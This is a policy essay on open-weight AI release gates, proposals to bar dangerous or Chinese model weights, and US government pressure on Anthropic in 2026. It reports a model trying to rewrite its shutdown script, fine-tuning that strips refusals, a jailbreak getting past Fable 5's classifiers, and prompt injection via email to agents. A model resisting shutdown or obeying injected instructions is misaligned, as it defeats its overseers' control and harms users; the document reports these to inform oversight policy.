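The company released its next model in stages. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model on the company's servers from 5 November 2026, and the company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished. A week gives testers some time to find a serious fault, but it is far too short for society to strengthen its defences. Announcing a date before the tests are finished also makes it more awkward to cancel the release.

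### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek used to tell users that it published the weights of all its models under the MIT licence. In December 2024 it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in pledging to test their models for severe threats, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Two years later it published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its strongest models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account.

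DeepSeek assesses each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical and biological hazards; harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale; and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models, then uses the comparison to assign the model one of three levels.

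| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, steps to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
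| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient margin of safety, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek rates each area separately because a model can trail the leaders overall and still have a worrying ability in one area, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. In a red-line analysis, its staff estimate how much risk would remain after precautions and compare that with a red line, the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to draw these lines and has no fixed numerical limits.

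Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company also considers a model's tendencies, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that does deceive them. This distinction is useful for a hosted service but less reassuring for published weights, because someone modifying the model may find it easier to change its inclinations than to give it a new ability.

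Every candidate for open release is tested in all four areas without the filters that DeepSeek runs around its hosted service. An outside evaluation published about a week before the policy shows that testing only the hosted version can miss much of a model's risky behaviour. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

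DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so it can sell API access to a model while keeping the weights private. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators separate from the staff who manage releases. It also promises to state in each model's public documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review the policy at least once a year.

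### A model at the gate

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Heron that is better than any open model at finding and exploiting software flaws but unremarkable in biology. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Heron | Leading closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 66 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological hazards | 50 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
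| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 38 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve Heron for its API first. Before publishing the weights, it would switch off the filters and test the model again in all four areas. The cyber score would then require a red-line analysis. Suppose the analysts conclude that Heron could help a criminal gang attack hospitals that are slow to update their software. The engineers could try to train some of the hacking ability out of the model. Alibaba and Tencent have done this with some of their models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. DeepSeek could also give security companies early access so that software makers can fix flaws before the weights are published.

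The ethics committee would then decide whether to approve the release. If it refused, DeepSeek could delay the release, substitute another version, limit some of Heron's abilities or offer it only as a hosted service, according to Inc. Russia. If Heron had scored 75 or more for cyberattacks, it would have been an L3 model in that area, and DeepSeek would have had to document that it was far enough below the red line. Heron's biology score would still require only the standard assessment.

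Suppose a rival releases an open model that scores 70 for cyberattacks while the committee is still deliberating. Heron still scores 66 and is as useful to a criminal as before, but it is now weaker than the strongest open model, so it drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. New closed models move the upper boundary in the same way. If the best closed score rose from 75 to 85, an unchanged open candidate scoring 78 would fall from L3 to L2.

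It makes sense to take rivals into account, because withholding Heron protects few people if criminals can already download a stronger model. Supporters of open release call this the marginal-risk argument. Thinking Machines relied partly on the same reasoning for Inkling, but considered a comparison with rival models insufficient by itself, because a model with no new dangerous ability may still make an existing ability easier to use. It therefore also looked at how easily people could customise Inkling and whether its handling of images and sound added to the danger.

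The larger problem is that a company that releases a strong model without testing it also lowers the standard for competitors that do test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises an earlier release decision for relying on "a moving target" and on a company's internal framework. Within weeks of that decision, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

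A fixed standard would not change with what other companies had published. For example, a government might test whether a model enables people with no laboratory training to complete a dangerous procedure that they fail without it. But experts would first have to agree on where to set the standard, and a company that was the only one to follow it could lose customers to rivals while the same ability remained free to download.

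DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches. Its red lines do not depend on rivals, but a model is checked against them only if it reaches L2 or L3. If the strongest open model were far over a red line, a slightly weaker model could also be over it and still count as L1. DeepSeek could close this gap by checking every model above a fixed level of ability against the red lines. It could still use the comparison with rivals to judge how much good withholding the weights would do.

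### Objections and replies

Tests before release may miss capabilities that others add later. Someone could train a published model on virology papers or connect it to better hacking tools, and the developer's tests would reveal little about the result. Supporters reply that testers can make similar changes themselves. OpenAI researchers did this for *gpt-oss* in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), using what they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats while it had access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the results with other open and closed models. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study had the same purpose. DeepSeek's test, as ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*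 (2026) describe it, removes only the hosted filters. That test is easier to pass because any safety training in the weights stays in place.

Even testers who try malicious fine-tuning cannot anticipate every method that people will invent after release, so a gate needs a margin of safety as well as a good test. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the published weights. Amodei points to joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, on training a model so that knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology is stored in separate modules, which the developer removes before release. AE Studio (2026) reports that the knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. If this works on the largest models, fewer of them would fail the gate.

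A company that decides whether its own models are safe to release also has a reason to approve them. DeepSeek chooses the tests, draws the red lines and appoints the committee, some of whose members come from the product and operations teams. It has not committed to publishing its full analyses of L3 models. Liu questions whether companies will keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and the record so far is poor. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Outside testers like the ones Thinking Machines used are an improvement, but the company still chose them and made the final decision. Amodei and MacCarthy would make testing compulsory so that companies could not skip it, but this would still require an independent body that can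 see the results and stop a release.

Critics of regulation point out that the cost of testing favours large companies. The usual reply is to exempt less capable models, which would spare most startups and universities, but a small company that builds a very capable model would still have to pay. Thinking Machines had roughly 200 employees when it launched Inkling, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*, and it managed internal tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study. It also had Nvidia as a partner, so its example is weak evidence that a university group or a company of ten people could do the same. Governments could pay for some of the testing.

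Amodei, the best-known advocate of mandatory testing, runs Anthropic, which sells closed models. He acknowledges that banning open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his aim, and the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic too. They would still affect open developers more, because the developer of a closed model that shows a dangerous ability can often add filters and sell it anyway, while the developer of an open model may have to withhold the weights. Anthropic could therefore gain from a rule that treats both kinds of model alike.

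That is a reason to examine the pass mark closely, but it does not show that testing is a bad idea. Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both publish weights, and both have adopted their own checks that a model must pass before release. DeepSeek also has a commercial interest in withholding its best model, because customers who want it would then have to pay for DeepSeek's hosted service. Outside reviewers would therefore need to check its reasons for withholding a model as well as for releasing one.

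## The case for barring dangerous or Chinese weights

People who want to ban some model weights give two separate reasons. The first is that models above some level of ability are too dangerous for anyone to publish, whether the developer is American or Chinese. The second is that American companies and agencies shouldn't depend on models made under Beijing's authority, even for routine work such as summarising customer calls. A law written for one purpose would do little for the other, because a ban on dangerous weights would still allow a small Chinese translation model, and a ban on Chinese models wouldn't stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights.

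### Weights that nobody should publish

Releasing a model's weights is permanent. A developer that wrongly withholds a harmless model loses some customers but can publish the weights later. If it publishes a model that turns out to help people make a pathogen, it cannot take the weights back. Tests before release make that mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. Proponents of a bar therefore argue that if the possible harm is large enough, no test result should justify publication.

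Many people, including Amodei and the signatories of the July open letter, accept the premise but reject the conclusion. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Amodei's reply to the letter quoted a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that people can strip the safeguards from released models and pass on copies that nobody monitors. The conclusion appeals most to people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, because no saving on software could make up for even a small chance of that.

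In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described a case that shows how quickly a dangerous ability can become public. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. By September, an American AI developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported that about $4,400 was enough to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Criminals can now keep that model permanently. But Anthropic's caution kept the ability from the public for only five months, and an American ban on publication would not have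 bound Zhipu.

A ban of this kind also needs a threshold and a way to measure whether a model exceeds it. It would therefore rely on the same imperfect tests as a release gate, but would allow no exceptions for a model that failed. The case for a fixed ceiling is stronger in biology than in software, where patches reduce some of the danger over time.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

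Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

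Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not mention published weights. But the ban on developing superintelligence would probably cover open models as well as closed ones, because a developer has to build a model before publishing it. The sponsors' summary also includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. That wording could matter more for open models, because anyone with the hardware can modify them. A published model that fell short of superintelligence might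 still be illegal if cheap fine-tuning would bring it to that level.

The harder case is a model that somebody else has already built, such as a Chinese one that an American uploads to a model hub. Whether uploading counts as deployment depends on how the law defines "deploy". A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have settled the question. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

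Sanders and Casar would also have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could do this with a model on a company's servers but not with downloaded copies, so the bill could work for open models only by preventing their release.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It lapses with the current Congress, and although Democrats will control both houses of the next one, President Trump could veto a new version. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

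### Dependence on Chinese models

The chairmen of the two House committees, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with Chinese network equipment. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two committees expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

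They also believe China wants foreign customers to become dependent on its models. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on economic and security relations with China, describes a cycle in which low prices bring in users, their work helps improve the models, and the improved models attract more users. By March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

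The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running that version even if Alibaba raises its prices or Beijing restricts exports. But it still depends on China for the next version, which matters if its competitors upgrade and it can't. Later versions can also carry stricter licences, as Moonshot's K3 does.

### Restrictions that Washington has considered

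In July 2026, Axios reported that officials had tried several times to restrict Chinese open models. PPC Land summarises the proposals:

- In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to export goods or technology to the organisations on it.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
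- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that relied on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. But by July, some of those officials had left and Kimi had become a serious competitor. One person familiar with the discussions said the government now preferred a slower, more durable approach, using procurement rules, public pressure and the threat of an Entity List designation. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

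*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, yet anyone can still download its weights, so listing a developer does not by itself make its published models unavailable.

In November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

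The government has placed its strictest limits on its own purchases. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. Reuters had reported the month before that a government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations, so agencies evidently had not been avoiding Chinese models in general.

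| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Issued in October 2026 | DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Federal use or purchase of models from "foreign entities of concern", and purchase of software that relies on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Still a proposal in October 2026 | Defence Department use or purchase of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, and of models derived from them |
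| House committees' recommendation | Published on 20 November 2026 | Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure |

The defence bill defines derivatives very broadly. Zhou says the definition covers models made from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). This would stop a supplier from renaming Kimi and selling it to the Pentagon. It could also exclude the Llama models that DeepSeek retrained, even though Meta made the originals. Zhou expects some contractors to rely less on Chinese models even where the law would still allow them.

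### The House committees' investigation

The House committees investigated for seven months, beginning in April 2026. They requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics, and consulted American developers of frontier AI, some of which compete with the models under investigation. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so the companies' experience does not show how a typical American business uses Chinese models.

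Nobody knows how widespread that use is. The committees cite the 41% Chinese share of downloads, but a download may lead to a product with millions of users or to nothing. Spending records are no better as a measure. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work still runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

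The public did not learn that Anysphere's main coding model, Composer 2, was based on Kimi until an independent developer identified the base model. This is the committees' best evidence that customers may not know what they are using. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

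DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting any that cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low bar for a large company, so the count is a poor measure of how much DoorDash relies on them. By DoorDash's estimate, replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which phone companies could not have done with Huawei's equipment.

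Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not establish a single cyberattack or leak of sensitive information from the three companies' use of the models. The committees also acknowledged that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

They did have evidence of weaknesses in some of the models. Independent researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This may be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage, but the customer gets insecure code either way. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If a company's agent reads emails from strangers, an attacker could hide such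 an instruction in one.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Besides the restrictions on government and critical infrastructure, they want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. Their largest proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. The restrictions would leave most private companies, including Airbnb, free to keep using Qwen.

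### Whether a ban on Chinese models would help

Amodei's objection that a ban on business use would miss the attackers is a good answer to the claim that such a ban would protect against cyberattacks. The House committees' own example supports it. In late September and early October, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, using, according to public reports, a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American companies to use DeepSeek would not have protected those banks.

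The objection is weaker against the argument about dependence, which concerns what happens to the businesses themselves. A ban would reduce their exposure to hidden faults and to changes in Chinese policy, if the government could enforce it on people who copy and rename the weights. It would probably affect Chinese developers little, since companies like Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing.

Other critics think the evidence of hidden danger is thin. Uren finds the committees vague about specific risks. Uren argues that their warning that ordinary tests may miss a fault applies to any AI system, and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the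 hash was made, but the check can't detect what the developer trained into the model.

Supporters of restrictions doubt that every company will be so careful. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Supporters can also argue that the lack of proof is weak reassurance because a deliberate backdoor would be so hard to find. That is a reasonable ground for keeping a model of uncertain origin out of a power station's controls, but not for banning it from summarising support calls, where a fault would do less damage and the company could replace the model fairly quickly.

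The last objection, which even Amodei accepts, is that a ban would protect the largest American AI companies from cheaper competitors. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating one. American businesses would bear the cost of a ban. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

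The committees propose to create competition at home by giving American developers of open models a lawful way to train on the outputs of the leading closed models. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the idea. If it worked, companies could stop using Chinese models without having to pay a closed provider for every token. Restricting private companies before those alternatives were ready would mainly raise prices and send customers to the established laboratories.

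## How governments have pressed developers of closed models

The argument for keeping dangerous weights private depends on a government being able to control a closed model through the company that holds it. In 2026 the US government tried this with Anthropic twice, first as a customer and then as a regulator. It also made looser arrangements with other large developers.

| Tool | What gives it force | What a company can do in reply | Main example in 2026 |
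|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The government's money, and its power to shut a supplier out of other public work | Refuse the terms and lose the business, or sue over the exclusion | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Informal request | Fear of something worse, and the wish to stay on good terms | Comply, bargain or refuse | OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Voluntary agreement | The threat of an order against a company that stays out | Negotiate the terms, or decline to join | The August review of closed models |
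| Binding order | Civil and criminal penalties | Obey, apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | The June export order on two Anthropic models |

Officials often use several of these at once. A request carries more weight when both sides know that an order could follow.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The fullest account of the later dispute is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits caused no dispute at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and,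 in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

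In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for the restrictions on surveillance and weapons. He argued that the law has fallen behind surveillance technology, since agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though later ones might be good enough. According to Common Dreams, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said earlier that day that the department wanted neither use of AI and that mass surveillance was illegal anyway.

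The sides disagreed about how much surveillance the law already permits and about who should decide, so the two exceptions could matter even if the Pentagon really wanted neither of the uses they excluded. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never claim a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable in the middle of an operation, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession.

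On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

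On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

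In the memo that justified the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither, and the government backed away from the claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't read the prompts, change the model or turn it off. A new version takes effect only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic could therefore enforce its two restrictions only through the contract, not by technical means. Although Claude is a closed model to the public, Anthropic had about as much control over it on the Pentagon's systems as a developer has over weights published under a restrictive licence.

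### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in that case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

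Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The officials' behaviour damaged their case. They kept negotiating with a company they had just called hostile, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to press reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

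Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. She objected to the wider measures, which cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from the private business of defence contractors. MeriTalk reports that the government did win on one claim as it applied to several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had taken any final action.

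On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government. This case arose under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Act's broader definition covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the person need not mean any harm. Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the Pentagon can do with the model, even if the company cannot access it after delivery.

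The majority relied on two pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Both look weaker given the facts Lin set out. The researchers appear to have been at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to remove the obstacle. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The appeals judges, however, applied a more lenient test. They had only to decide whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law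 in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals majority, considering largely the same events, thought the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, which is not protected speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent, as the other statute does.

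On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

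Meanwhile the FASCSA exclusion stands. A defence contractor must remove Claude from its Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, but it can keep using Claude for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the majority's reasoning could reach far beyond AI. Under that reasoning, a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills might count as a risk, because it could also disrupt a system the government relies on.

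The ruling gives the Pentagon a strong threat in its next negotiation, but it has not changed what Anthropic will agree to. The company told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, and it still kept both restrictions. The Pentagon got the right to stop buying the company's products and to make its contractors stop too. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. A government with several suppliers can often get the terms it wants by switching between them instead of making one give in.

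### The export order of June 2026

The second dispute concerned Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous.

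According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trouble began when researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Someone at a US company then took the matter to senior officials.

The government and Anthropic give very different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks gave the government's version, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak in effect gave users a working cyber weapon, and described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

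Anthropic gave its own version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June without details of the security concern, which officials had described only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company called this a narrow jailbreak and said no tester had found a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The statement did not address Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault.

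The order was an is-informed letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

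After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for users the government had approved, while the more heavily guarded public version remained unavailable. That order made sense if the government was worried about who was using the model.

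The Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American law requires approval of an AI model before release, however. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

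Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When that happens, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model.

It is harder to settle whether the original fault justified the order. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Kimi's weights are open, so if these results are right, the order kept Americans from using Fable for 18 days while a model equally capable of these tasks was free to download. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government have the report and can repeat the tests. Officials could still have feared that a trick that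 got past the safeguards once would also work for more harmful requests, and Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique on four points:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
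- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point if, as Anthropic says, older models could do the same work. With such a scale, a government could state in advance what score would lead it to act, which would help both companies and officials. It would be better if someone other than the developers drew up the scale.

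### The legal grounds for the order

In the June letter, the Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

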